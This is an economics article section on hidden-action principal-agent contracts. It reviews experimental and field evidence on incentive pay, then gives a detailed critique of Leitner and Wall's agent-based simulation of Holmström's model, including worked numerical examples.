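Weak incentives within companies may have the same explanation. An employee uses the company's equipment and reputation, and it is hard to measure how well he looks after them. High rewards for current sales would lead him to neglect them. An owner bears the losses from such neglect himself, so he can have strong incentives for sales as well. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees, who run their own restaurants under the chain's name, kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay. They also cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent agents elsewhere.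 Both patterns fit the theory, but companies also choose which restaurants and sales districts to keep, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of measurement.

A company can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmström and Milgrom find that it should group the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and those that are hard to measure into another. It can then give the first worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. If one employee has to do both kinds of task, the company can limit what else he does with his time. They suggest that a company can allow a salesperson on commission more personal business during working hours than an office worker on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to his customers.

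## How people behave under incentive contracts

Economists find it hard to test Holmström's model on company records because the records don't include effort. In a laboratory, researchers can have one volunteer play the principal and another the agent, let them agree on a contract for real money, and observe the effort hidden from the principal. Studies of real workplaces mostly test a narrower claim, that people produce more when their pay depends on output. In both settings, agents behave much as the model predicts, but principals depart from it more often.

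### Fair offers

Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, found that participants who played agents tended to choose the action that maximized their own expected profit. Those who played principals offered contracts that differed from the theory's predictions. They paid at least as much after a good outcome as after a bad one, did not expose the agent to a loss, and did not leave the agent with more profit than they kept themselves.

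The last two habits do not fit the standard theory. It predicts that the principal will push the agent down to his reservation utility, and that a risk-neutral agent may have to bear heavy losses, like the agent who buys the whole project for 44 and gets nothing back if it fails. In *Théories du comportement dans une relation principal-agent, avec action dissimulée*, Keser and Willinger (2007) built a "fair-offer" theory from these habits and compared it with the standard one. Under a fair offer, the principal fully insures the agent against losses and leaves him at most half of the net surplus, which is the average outcome minus the cost of effort. Keser and Willinger found that the fair-offer theory predicts less well as the net surplus falls.

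The project example suggests a reason. Hard work costs the risk-neutral agent 20, and he will choose it only if he is paid at least 50 more after success than after failure. If he must never lose money, he has to get at least 20 after failure and so 70 after success, which leaves him 40 on average after his costs. That is well under half of the net surplus of 140 when success is worth 200, but two-thirds of the surplus of 60 when success is worth 100. In the second case, the principal cannot protect him from losses, motivate him and keep half the surplus for herself all at once.

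Some of this fairness may come from hard bargaining by agents. In *Fair Offers in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship with Hidden Actions*, principals again offered more than the theory predicts, and they offered more when the same pair stayed together than when partners changed. Agents turned down unequal offers in the early rounds to get better ones later. In Holmström's model the principal makes a single offer, so the agent gains nothing by refusing one that meets his participation constraint.

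Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let principals choose between sharing the revenue, a bonus contract and a "trust" contract. A large majority chose to share the revenue, which was also the most efficient choice.

### Whether the contract can mention the outcome

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, tested what happens when the principal cannot tie pay to the outcome. They put 754 students in Cologne into pairs that met only once. A project brought the principal either 26 or 14. Working hard cost the agent 4 and gave a five in six chance of 26, while the project always brought 14 if he did not work hard. The instructions never mentioned effort, and the agent just chose whether to roll a die. The two bargained over the contract by making offers in turn, and each got 5 if they failed to agree.

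In half of the versions, the contract could pay different amounts for success and failure. Hard work is then worthwhile for a risk-neutral agent if success pays at least 4.8 more than failure, and in theory hidden effort should do no harm. In the other half, only the principal learned the outcome, so the contract could only set a flat wage. In theory, an agent whose effort is hidden should then slack. For comparison, Hoppe and Schmitz also ran versions in which the contract could specify the effort itself. Only some pairs could send each other written messages.

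| Share of pairs in which the agent worked hard | Effort hidden | Effort written into the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Pay can depend on the outcome, no messages | 61% | 81% |
| Pay can depend on the outcome, messages | 81% | 87% |
| Flat wage only, no messages | 6% | 70% |
| Flat wage only, messages | 40% | 65% |

In all eight versions, the most common effort level was the one the theory predicts. Hidden effort did the most damage when the contract could not depend on the outcome, which is the theory's central claim.

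Agents responded closely to the incentive constraint. In the two versions with hidden effort and outcome-based pay, 73 contracts had a large enough gap between the payments to satisfy the constraint, and the agent worked hard under 65 of them. Another 17 contracts had too small a gap, and the agent worked hard under only one of them.

The theory predicts no loss from hidden effort when players are risk-neutral, but there was a 20-point loss among pairs who could not send messages. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute it to the principal's doubt about whether the agent understands that hard work pays him. When the agent could explain that working was in his interest, the remaining loss was no longer statistically significant. Among pairs who could send messages, the most common contract, chosen by 15 of the 47 pairs, paid the agent 9 after failure and 15 after success. It gives both parties the same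 profit in either case, provided the agent works. Among pairs who could not send messages, the most common contract paid 7 and 15, which gives the agent a stronger incentive and also splits the money equally if he slacks.

### Generous pay and promises

In a gift-exchange experiment, an employer pays more than she has to, and the worker can respond with extra effort although his pay does not depend on it. Ernst Fehr and colleagues published an early one in 1993. Hoppe and Schmitz point out that in most such experiments effort determines the outcome exactly, so the employer can see whether the worker has returned the favour. They add that Brown and colleagues (2004) found the effect weak between people who meet only once, even when effort is visible. The flat-wage version of Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment is a harder test of the effect because the pairs met once and effort was hidden.

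Without messages, generosity almost disappeared. Half of the contracts set a wage of 7, the amount the theory predicts, and only 3 of 47 pairs ended in hard work. With messages, 25 of the 47 contracts set a wage of 10 or more. The next table groups the contracts from the version with messages, with profits calculated from the wages and effort levels that Hoppe and Schmitz report.

| Flat wage | Contracts | Agents who worked hard | Principal's average profit |
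|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 22 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 10 to 12 | 11 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 13 or 14 | 14 | 12 | 8.9 |

Each of the 19 agents who worked hard would have earned 4 more by slacking, and the principal would never have known for certain. Generous principals did better on average, although the numbers are small and some of these principals probably raised the wage because the agent had already promised to work.

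Promises seem to have had a large effect on effort. Two students who read the messages without knowing the purpose of the study found a promise in about two-thirds of the cases that ended in hard work and in under 2 per cent of the rest. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that agents feel guilty when they break their word, as Charness and Dufwenberg had argued in 2006 after an experiment with a fixed wage of 14. Reciprocity alone cannot explain the result, because it should also have worked without messages. Extra effort is not always a sign of reciprocity either, since simulated agents with no sense of fairness can also work harder than the optimal contract requires.

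Holmström's model leaves out guilt and promise-keeping, so it doesn't account for agents who work hard under a flat wage because they promised to. But promises only partly made up for the lack of incentive pay. With messages, 40 per cent of the pairs ended in hard work under a flat wage, compared with 81 per cent when pay could depend on the outcome.

### Windshields and trees

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging about 20 dollars per window. It still guaranteed them roughly their old wage of 11 dollars an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers over 19 months, most of whom worked under both systems.

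Average output rose from 2.69 to 3.23 windows a day. Demand for car windows depends partly on the weather, so Lazear also compared installers on the two systems after allowing for the month and year. He reports a gain of 36 per cent, but this is a difference in the logarithm of output, equivalent to a gain of about 43 per cent. The published article, Lazear (2000), gives 44 per cent.

To find out how much of the gain came from people working harder, Lazear compared each installer's output before and after the switch. This lowered the estimated gain from 0.36 to 0.20 in logarithms, and 0.20 is equivalent to about 22 per cent. Slightly more than half of the gain therefore came from the same people producing more. Most of the rest probably came from changes in who worked there, although the order in which the company switched its branches may also have contributed. A piece rate makes the job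 more attractive to fast installers, who earn nothing extra for their speed under an hourly wage. More installers left each month after the switch, but the increase was smaller among those who produced more. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent, nearly all because of turnover rather than the same people taking fewer sick days.

The installers and the company shared the gain. A given installer earned about 10 per cent more, while the average labour cost per window fell from 44 to 35 dollars.

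Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model would predict careless work when a company pays only for quantity. Safelite dealt with this by making installers who broke a windshield replace it on their own time and pay for the glass. In another arrangement, a randomly chosen colleague had to redo the job without pay, which gave the whole shop a reason to pressure careless installers.

Lazear could not rule out every other cause, because the company had new managers and chose when to switch each branch. Shearer (2004) avoided this problem in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* by assigning pay at random. For the study, a tree-planting company in British Columbia paid nine of its planters a piece rate of 17 to 20 cents a tree on some days and a fixed wage on an equal number of days. The planters did not know they were in an experiment. The company told them it had not yet agreed a price for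 some of the land.

| | Piece rate | Fixed wage |
|---|---|---|
| Planter-days | 60 | 60 |
| Trees per day | 1,256 | 1,037 |
| Earnings per day (dollars) | 231 | 217 |
| Labour cost per tree (cents) | 18.6 | 21.4 |

Shearer estimates that the gain was about 20 per cent after allowing for differences between the three plots of land. It ranged from 8 per cent on the plot with the hardest ground to 31 per cent on another. All nine men planted more on the piece rate, though one planted only 15 more trees a day. The same men worked under both systems, so hiring and quitting had no effect on the result. The overall gain is close to the 22 per cent that Lazear found when he compared the same installers under both pay systems.

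The planters planted over a thousand trees a day even when their pay did not depend on output, whereas an agent in the basic model would do as little as he could. A supervisor watched them, and they knew that they would soon be back on piece rates. The fixed wage in the experiment was also generous for the effort it brought. Shearer estimates that if the company moved permanently to a well-chosen fixed wage, the labour cost per tree would be only 2.7 per cent higher than under piece rates, compared with 15 per cent in the table.

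Both studies show that people respond strongly to pay. They do not test how the principal should deal with hidden effort, because luck hardly affected the measure of what a worker had done. Safelite's computers counted every window, and the planting company knew how many trees each man had planted.

Their evidence about principals fits the theory less well. Safelite's profits rose after the switch, and Lazear concludes that its earlier pay system had not been the best one. *On the Elasticity of Effort for Piece Rates*, which uses payroll records from a tree-planting company in British Columbia, estimates that the company's profits would rise by at least 17 per cent if it adopted the contract that principal-agent theory recommends. Such records can easily mislead, since planters produced less when the piece rate was higher, but only because the company pays more per tree on difficult ground.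 After correcting for this, the study estimates that a 1 per cent higher piece rate raises effort by about 2.2 per cent.

Kato's study of many firms also found that productivity rises with the share of pay that depends on performance, and that group rewards raise it more than individual rewards do. A single-agent model does not easily explain the advantage of group rewards, since each member of a group gets only a fraction of what his own effort earns. But the result fits Holmström's warning that comparing individuals discourages cooperation.

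### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

In the formula β = 1/(1 + rcσ²), the agent's share falls as luck matters more, but only if people dislike risk. The Cologne students seemed to dislike it. When the contract specified hard work but could include only a flat wage, the principal carried all the risk. The most common wage for hard work was then 12, which gave the principal 12 on average and the agent a certain 8. A wage of 14 would have split the average profit equally. Pairs who could send messages discussed risk about three times as often in this version as when they could share the risk.

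Evidence from real contracts is much less favourable to the formula. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collects studies of how the strength of incentives varies with risk. Of 11 studies of executives, most of which measured risk by the volatility of returns, three found the predicted negative link, three found a positive one and five found neither. All three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers keep a larger share of the harvest when it is more variable. In retailing, companies are more likely to franchise outlets where business is riskier, and franchising gives the person running the outlet strong incentives.

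Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects how much the principal lets the agent decide. He imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. In Canada the company knows how to do business, so it tells the manager what to do, checks that he does it and pays him a salary. In Armenia it does not know what he should be doing, so it gains little from checking how he spends his time. It leaves the decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profit. The riskier project then has the stronger incentives, even though the manager's pay is harder to predict. Prendergast accepts that bearing risk makes employees worse off, but he thinks the effect of uncertainty on delegation may often be larger.

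Prendergast's explanation requires a good measure of output. If accounts are easier to doctor in Armenia than in Canada, paying for reported profit becomes less attractive where the company knows least, and the negative link between risk and incentive pay can return. This fits the evidence quite well. The link is positive where output is fairly easy to measure, as with harvests or a shop's sales, and the results are mixed for executives, whose performance is harder to judge. But Prendergast developed the theory to explain this pattern, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

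Another explanation is consistent with the formula. People who mind risk less may choose riskier jobs, so the agent's risk aversion r may differ between jobs. With c = 1, an agent with r = 2 in a job where the variance of luck is 0.5 should get a share of 0.5. An agent with r = 0.25 in a job with a variance of 2 should get 0.67. A researcher who compared the two without knowing their attitudes to risk would find stronger incentives in the riskier job, although both contracts follow the formula.

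Some studies support the prediction, including *The Negative Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, which uses evidence from the American whaling industry. But the wider evidence is weak even for farming, which economists have long used as an example of risk-sharing. In *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, Allen and Lueck (1999) note that few studies have looked at risk and the choice of farm contracts together. They point out that in one of these, by Rao in 1971, landlords and tenants were less likely to share the harvest of riskier crops, though they should have shared those crops more often if sharecropping were meant to spread risk. Researchers rarely have data on how much discretion an agent has or how much he minds risk, so comparing contracts alone cannot show whether the trade-off is absent or hidden by other differences between jobs.

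## Turning the model into a simulation

In the experiments and workplaces described above, agents mostly did what their contracts rewarded, but principals often chose contracts that were not optimal in theory. Holmström's principal always chooses the best contract because she knows the probability of every outcome at every level of effort before she makes her offer. In the simulations by Leitner, Wall and Reinwald, the principal lacks this knowledge and the agent lacks part of it. The simulations show how close the two come to the best contract over 20 periods of trial and error.

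### Agentization

In *Using Agentization for Exploring Firm and Labor Dynamics* (2011), Guerrero and Axtell use the word "agentization" for turning a neoclassical model, in which people know their options and choose the best one, into a computational model. They propose classifying the model's assumptions so that a researcher can study how each one affects the predictions. Leitner and D. A. Behrens used the method in a 2015 paper on hurdle rates, the minimum returns that companies require from investments. Leitner and Wall later applied it to Holmström's model.

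An agent-based model is a program containing separate decision makers, each with its own information and rules. Modellers call all of them agents, including the principal. Below, "agent" still means only the person who does the work.

Turning Holmström's model into a simulation means adding assumptions as well as removing them. A computer needs exact functions where Holmström has general ones. Contracting also has to be repeated, because a principal who does not know the best contract needs several attempts to find it. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2020) give this reason for moving from one period to many in *An Agent-Based Model of Delegation Relationships With Hidden-Action*. The modeller must then decide how both parties learn and how the principal searches, which Holmström's model does not need to specify. Any of these added assumptions may be responsible for a result.

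### Information for judging and information for deciding

Holmström's informativeness principle is about signals that help the principal judge the agent, such as the cause of a machine's failure. Accounting researchers call this decision-influencing information, because it changes what the agent chooses to do. Decision-facilitating information helps people make better-informed choices. For example, a forecast of next month's demand helps a company set a sensible sales target, even if the company learns nothing from it about the salesperson.

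Leitner and Wall (2019), in *Decision-facilitating information in hidden-action setups*, argue that Holmström's model assumes away most problems with decision-facilitating information, because the parties have nothing to find out before they decide. They cite Schäffer and Steiners (2005), who found managers fairly satisfied with their accounting data but less satisfied with their information about competitors and the likelihood of outside events.

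Leitner and Wall's simulation therefore limits what the parties know about the environment and what the principal knows about the possible efforts. Their later study, *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information* (2021), describes the model most fully. The table compares their model with Holmström's.

| | Holmström: principal | Holmström: agent | Simulation: principal | Simulation: agent |
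|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of θ | Knows | Knows | Does not know | Does not know |
| Possible efforts | Knows all | Knows all | Sees part at a time | Knows all |
| How effort and θ produce x | Knows | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| The agent's preferences and alternatives | Knows | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| The outcome, once it occurs | Sees | Sees | Sees | Sees |
| The agent's effort | Does not see | Knows | Does not see | Knows |
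| θ, once it occurs | Does not see | Can work out | Estimates | Sees |
| Record of past periods | None | None | Her last m estimates | His last m observations |

The principal still knows the agent's utility function exactly, including how much he dislikes effort. In practice, an employer would probably find this harder to learn than the average effect of luck.

### The functions

Leitner and Wall use these functions in both studies:

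x = 50a + θ

s(x) = φx

agent's utility = (1 − e^(−0.5φx))/0.5 − 0.1a².

Each unit of effort adds 50 to the outcome, and the principal keeps (1 − φ)x. The agent's pay is a proportion φ of the outcome, with no fixed part. The number 0.5 is his risk aversion. His utility from pay approaches 2 as pay rises but never reaches it, so even a fortune could not persuade him to work harder than about 4.5, where his disutility of effort would also be 2. (The text of the 2021 study says that productivity lies between 0 and 1, but its list of parameters sets it at 50.)

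The environment θ is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5, 25, 45 or 65 per cent of the best outcome. The best outcome is about 96, so the standard deviation ranges from about 4.8 in the calmest setting to 62 in the most turbulent. In the most turbulent setting, the outcome would be negative about 6 per cent of the time even if the agent worked at the benchmark level. His pay would then be negative too, so he would owe the principal money.

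### One period

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Contract | The principal has a target effort in mind and offers the share φ that should lead the agent to choose it |
| 2. Acceptance | The agent accepts if he expects at least his reservation utility |
| 3. Effort | He chooses the effort that is best for him, given the share and his forecast of θ |
| 4. Environment | The computer draws θ |
| 5. Outcome | Both see x, and the principal pays the agent φx |
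| 6. Learning | He records θ, and she records x minus 50 times her target |
| 7. Search | She compares the old target with two random alternatives and keeps the best one for the next period |

Each party forecasts θ as the average of the last m values in its own record. Leitner and Wall set m to one, three or unlimited. The first target is random.

The principal's estimate in step 6 assumes that the agent did what she planned. If the outcome is lower than expected, she attributes it to bad luck and never to low effort by the agent.

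### Setting the share

In Leitner and Wall's formula for step 1, the principal chooses the share φ between 0 and 1 that maximises her utility, given the outcome she expects from her target. But if the expected outcome is already fixed, her utility is (1 − φ) times that outcome, so the best φ is zero. The formula makes sense only with the incentive constraint added, and elsewhere in the study they say that the share should lead the agent to choose the target.

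With a forecast of θ̂, the agent's condition for his best effort is

50φ e^(−0.5φ(50a + θ̂)) = 0.2a.

The principal puts in her target for a and solves for φ. She cannot always find an answer. Write w for the agent's expected pay, φ(50a + θ̂). Multiplying both sides by the expected outcome gives

50w e^(−0.5w) = 0.2a(50a + θ̂).

The left side reaches its maximum of 100/e, or about 36.8, when w is 2. The target times the expected outcome can therefore be at most about 184. With a forecast of zero, this limits effort to about 1.92. A larger share would make the agent better off, but another unit of money would then be worth less to him, so he would work less.

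### Where the principal searches

The principal sees only part of the range of possible targets at a time. In a local search, she looks at a band around the old target that covers 1/q of the range, where q is 3, 5 or 10. In a global search, she looks everywhere else in the range. If the old target is no longer possible, she has to search globally.

Otherwise the choice depends on her last estimate of θ and on δ, her tendency to search globally, which is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Leitner and Wall fit a normal distribution to the estimates she remembers and find the threshold that luck should fall below with probability δ. According to the printed rule, she searches globally if her last estimate is at or above this threshold. With δ at 0.75, she should therefore search globally about a quarter of the time, and after good luck.

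Leitner and Wall's explanation contradicts the rule as printed. They say that a higher δ makes global search more likely, and that the principal searches farther away when she is unhappy because the environment has hurt the outcome. The inequality is probably a misprint, since reversing it would make the rule agree with both statements. The same inequality appears in both studies, as does a formula for the normal distribution that is missing its square.

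Published code from a related study by Reinwald, Leitner and Wall supports this reading. In *A_bekannt_agentization_v4_limitedMemory.m*, the main file of the *ProjectSarah* repository, the principal searches globally when her estimate is below the threshold. However, that study limits only the parties' memory and does not vary δ, so the file does not prove which rule Leitner and Wall ran.

With a memory of one period, neither version of the rule works. The principal remembers a single estimate, which is its own average and has no spread, so there is no distribution to fit and δ can have no effect. Leitner and Wall report, as a finding about organisations, that the search strategy makes no difference when information about the environment is poor. For a one-period memory, this result follows from how they define the threshold.

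The code differs from the published description in other ways:

- In a global search, the principal draws three new targets and forgets the old one, so she can end up with a lower target than before.
- The agent's expected utility is stored but never compared with his reservation utility, which is zero, so he never refuses a contract. The participation constraint can matter only through the lower end of the principal's search range.
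- Both parties start with a forecast of zero and count it as their first observation. Since the true average is also zero, they begin with one correct piece of information that the published formulas do not give them.

### Two periods with numbers

The following example uses the published formulas, with a memory of one period, q = 5 and a reservation utility of zero. The random draws are invented, but their size is typical of the setting with the second-lowest randomness.

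| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of θ | 0 | −20 |
| Possible targets | 0 to 1.92 | 0.8 to 2.13 |
| Target | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Share φ | 0.57% | 0.92% |
| Agent's effort | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Actual θ | −20 | 15 |
| Outcome | 40 | 100 |
| Agent's pay | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Principal keeps | 39.8 | 99.1 |
| Her estimate of θ | −20 | 15 |

The principal starts with a random target of 1.2. She expects an outcome of 50 × 1.2 = 60, and a share of 0.57 per cent is just enough to make 1.2 the agent's best choice. Bad luck reduces the outcome to 40. She subtracts the expected 60 and correctly records the effect of luck as −20.

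Both parties now expect another −20, which changes the range of possible targets. The agent expects to earn less from any given share, so an extra unit of money is worth more to him, and the principal could get him to exert effort of up to 2.13. A target below about 0.8 would produce so little that the cheapest suitable share would not compensate him for his effort.

A local search would cover targets from about 1.07 to 1.33. Suppose she searches globally instead and finds 0.9 and 1.7. Her expected profit is 24.9 from a target of 0.9, 39.8 from the old target of 1.2, and 64.4 from 1.7, so she chooses 1.7. Leitner and Wall note that she always picks the highest effort she finds. Half a unit more effort brings in 25 and, in this example, adds only about 0.4 in pay.

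In period 2 luck is good, and the forecast for period 3 becomes 15. The highest possible target falls to about 1.77, so the principal can keep the target of 1.7. If θ had been 40, the highest possible target would have fallen to about 1.56, and the principal would have had to abandon a target that had just worked well and start again from a random one.

### The benchmark

To judge the results, Leitner and Wall compare the agent's effort with an optimal effort a*, the effort under the share that is best for a principal with full information. They do not print its value, but it follows from the model's functions. Setting θ to its mean of zero gives the following.

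| Share φ | Agent's effort | Outcome | Agent's pay | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.09 | 54.5 | 0.27 | 54.3 |
| 1% | 1.65 | 82.7 | 0.83 | 81.8 |
| 2% | 1.92 | 95.9 | 1.92 | 93.9 |
| 3% | 1.86 | 93.0 | 2.79 | 90.2 |
| 5% | 1.63 | 81.5 | 4.07 | 77.4 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 60.5 | 6.05 | 54.5 |

The best share is almost exactly 2 per cent, which gives an effort of 1.92 and an outcome of 96. This effort is close to the most that any share can induce. Offering more than about 2.1 per cent costs the principal money and also reduces the agent's effort.

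Leitner and Wall's optimisation problem for a* contains averages over θ, but the code calculates the optimum with θ fixed at its mean. The agent's average utility over luck is not the same as its utility at average luck. The code afterwards sets the standard deviation of luck as a percentage of the optimal outcome, so the amount of luck cannot affect the benchmark. The file uses the same productivity and risk aversion as Leitner and Wall's studies. Their results also fit a benchmark of 1.92, because in all four settings agents with unlimited memory end up at roughly 90 per cent or more of a*, and they could not come that close to a much higher figure.

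The 2 per cent share depends heavily on the choice of functions. In the 2020 model by Reinwald and colleagues, a unit of effort adds 1 to the outcome instead of 50, and the disutility of effort is a²/2. The same calculation gives a best share of about 45 per cent and an effort of 0.41. Their principal also never looks for targets above the benchmark effort, whereas Leitner and Wall's principal can.

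### Holmström's optimum is far away

Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2024), in *Source-code and datasets for: Performance-based pay and limited information access*, describe their benchmark as the second-best solution of Holmström's model. But the benchmark is the best contract only among those of the form φx, while Holmström's principal can choose a contract of any form.

If θ were always zero, the principal could reach the first-best. She would pay the agent about 8.1 for an outcome of at least 221.6 and nothing for less. His effort would be 4.43 instead of 1.92, and she would earn about 214 instead of 94.

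A proportional rule does so badly because φ sets both how much the agent gains from extra effort and how much he earns altogether, and the more he earns, the less he cares about earning more. He ends up with a utility of 0.87, although he would accept zero. If the contract had a fixed part, as in the linear contracts discussed earlier, the principal could raise the agent's share and lower his total pay at the same time.

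The benchmark is still far from optimal when luck has a small effect on the outcome. In the setting with the least randomness, the principal could pay a bonus of 6 if the outcome is at least 200 and nothing otherwise. The agent would then choose an effort of about 4.2, miss the bonus less than 2 per cent of the time and expect slightly more than his reservation utility. The principal's average profit would be about 204, more than twice the benchmark profit. Because the principal could use Mirrlees's rare penalties, no exact Holmström optimum exists here unless pay has a lower limit.

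Leitner and Wall acknowledge that they consider only a linear rule, and they suggest studying others. Because of this restriction, an agent who reaches 95 per cent of a* is close to the effort he would make under the best proportional contract, but he would work more than twice as hard under a much better contract.

### Luck without risk

The simulated agent puts a single forecast of θ into his utility function and chooses as if it were certain to be correct, so unlike Holmström's agent, he ignores risk. The principal uses a single forecast in the same way when she predicts his choice. The agent's risk aversion still makes each extra unit of money worth less to him than the last, but he asks for no compensation for uncertain pay.

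Luck therefore affects the simulated parties only by misleading them. A simulated pair who knew that θ averages zero would choose the same 2 per cent share in all four settings, whereas in the earlier formula the best linear share falls as luck increases.

It is possible to work out what would happen if both parties took luck into account but kept the proportional rule. With normal luck, the agent's condition becomes

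50φ e^(−25φa + φ²σ²/8) = 0.2a,

and the principal chooses the φ that maximises (1 − φ)50a, provided that the agent's average utility is at least zero.

| Standard deviation of θ | Best share | Effort | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck ignored (the benchmark) | 2.0% | 1.92 | 94 |
| 4.8 | 2.0% | 1.92 | 94 |
| 24 | 2.1% | 1.95 | 95 |
| 43 | 44% | 4.38 | 123 |
| 62 | 19% | 4.27 | 172 |

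The benchmark is accurate in the two calmer settings but badly wrong in the other two. When luck varies a lot, an agent with a large share risks very low pay, and he fears this enough to work hard to make it less likely. The principal exploits his fear until he is only just willing to sign, and she earns more when luck varies a lot than when it varies little.

We should not expect real employees to react like this, because the result depends on the exponential utility function, under which large losses are extremely painful, and on a contract that can make the agent pay the principal. But the result does mean that the simulation's functions, combined with Holmström's assumptions about knowledge, do not lead to the benchmark in the two noisier settings. The benchmark is what the simulated parties could achieve if they knew the average of θ and every possible effort but still ignored risk,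 so it is a reasonable standard for how well they learn and search.

### Is the action still hidden?

In both of Leitner and Wall's studies, the principal and the agent have the same length of memory. They start with the same forecast, so the share meant to lead the agent to choose the principal's target does so. When the principal subtracts 50 times her target from the outcome, she gets the true θ, and the two records stay identical in this and every later period. Leitner and Wall mention in a footnote that her estimate is exact as long as only one piece of information is missing. This is always the case when the memories are equal.

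Because the principal in the simulation cannot see effort or θ, she has to offer an incentive, but unlike Holmström's principal, she does not also have to pay the agent for bearing risk. Errors in the simulation arise because both parties expect the same wrong θ or because the principal has not yet found a better target.

Private information starts to matter when the principal's and agent's memories differ. Suppose that in period 3 of the example the principal still remembers only the last period, while the agent remembers both. She forecasts 15 and he forecasts −2.5. If she keeps the effort target of 1.7, she offers a share of 1.31 per cent. Since he expects a lower outcome than she does, he works harder than she planned, with an effort of about 1.83. If θ is then zero, the outcome is 91.4, and she records 91.4 − 85 = 6.4 as good luck when it came from his extra effort. This error carries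 into her next forecast.

A far-sighted agent could take advantage of this. If the principal expects good luck, she has to offer a larger share to reach the same target, because she thinks the agent will also expect good luck and so care less about extra money. For a target of 1.7, the share is 1.07 per cent with a forecast of zero and 1.31 per cent with a forecast of 15. The agent could work slightly harder than he otherwise would, at almost no loss to himself, and let her attribute the extra output to the environment. The simulated agent never does this, because he considers each period separately.

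## What limited information does to effort

Leitner and Wall used the same design for their 2019 and 2021 studies. They combined the three lengths of memory, three widths of local search (a tenth, a fifth or a third of the range), three tendencies to search globally and four levels of luck into 108 settings, and simulated each one 700 times over 20 periods. They report the agent's effort as a fraction of the benchmark effort, which is about 1.92. The principal's first target is random, so effort in period 1 averages about half the benchmark.

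In these studies, the principal and the agent have the same forecasts, so the agent's effort differs from the benchmark only when the principal chooses a different target.

### How close effort comes to the benchmark

The table shows the average effort in period 20 when the principal's tendency to search globally is 0.5. The columns are ordered by the standard deviation of luck, from calmest to most turbulent.

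| Memory | Width of local search | 4.8 | 24 | 43 | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | A tenth | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| One period | A third | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Three periods | A tenth | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Three periods | A third | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| All periods | A tenth | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All periods | A third | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

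Memory affects effort far more than the width of the search does. In the calmest setting with the narrowest search, effort reaches 0.74 of the benchmark with one period of memory and about 0.95 with full memory. Most of the gain comes from the first few periods remembered. In that setting, Leitner and Wall find that the shortfalls over all 20 periods total about 7 times the benchmark effort with one period of memory, 3.15 times with three periods and 2.95 times with full memory.

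Effort varies widely around the averages for one period of memory. In the most turbulent setting, it exceeds the benchmark in about a fifth of the periods, by 30 per cent on average. In the other four-fifths, it must therefore average little more than half the benchmark.

Leitner and Wall conclude that the principal generally cannot achieve the optimal sharing rule when information is limited. The abstract in the University of Klagenfurt's *Paper on the agentization of the hidden-action model* describes the rule only as difficult to achieve. This milder claim fits the results better, since a principal and agent with full memory come within about 10 per cent of the benchmark even in the most turbulent setting. But a principal who finds a nearly perfect target is unlikely to keep it for long.

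### The highest effort a share can buy

The reason is that the range of possible targets moves whenever the forecast changes. The target multiplied by the expected outcome can be at most about 184. If the forecast of luck is θ̂, the expected outcome is 50a + θ̂. Dividing by 50 gives the highest effort that any share can induce, which is the positive root of

a² + θ̂a/50 = 3.68.

This equation follows from Leitner and Wall's functions, though they do not print it. When the forecast is negative, there is also a minimum target, below which the agent would not sign. The table uses a reservation utility of zero for the agent.

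| Forecast of luck | Lowest possible target | Highest possible target | Share at the highest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 1.51 | 2.36 | 2.6% |
| −20 | 0.79 | 2.13 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.92 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.9% |
| 40 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.7% |

The highest target falls as the forecast rises because an agent who expects to be well paid anyway is harder to motivate.

### The Sisyphus effect

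Suppose both parties forecast luck of zero, and the principal has worked her target up to 1.8 over several periods, close to the highest possible target of 1.92. Luck then turns out to be 20, and the outcome is 110 instead of the expected 90. With one period of memory, both parties now expect luck of 20 again. This lowers the highest possible target to 1.73, and no share will persuade the agent to choose 1.8 again.

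The principal has to give up the target. She can tell whether a particular target is possible, but she doesn't know the upper limit. Leitner and Wall point out that if she did, she would choose that limit and wouldn't need to search. She therefore starts again from a random point in the range, perhaps as low as 0.5, and works up until another good period pushes her target out of the range. They call this the Sisyphus effect, after the man in Greek myth who had to roll a boulder up a hill forever and saw it roll back down each time.

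She loses better targets more easily. The next table shows, from the equation above, how often one period's luck would put a target out of reach when both parties remember only that period.

| Target | Forecast that rules it out | Luck 4.8 | Luck 24 | Luck 43 | Luck 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Above 2 | 35% | 47% | 48% | 49% |
| 1.8 | Above 12 | Under 1% | 31% | 39% | 42% |
| 1.7 | Above 23 | Almost never | 17% | 30% | 35% |
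| 1.5 | Above 48 | Almost never | 2% | 13% | 22% |

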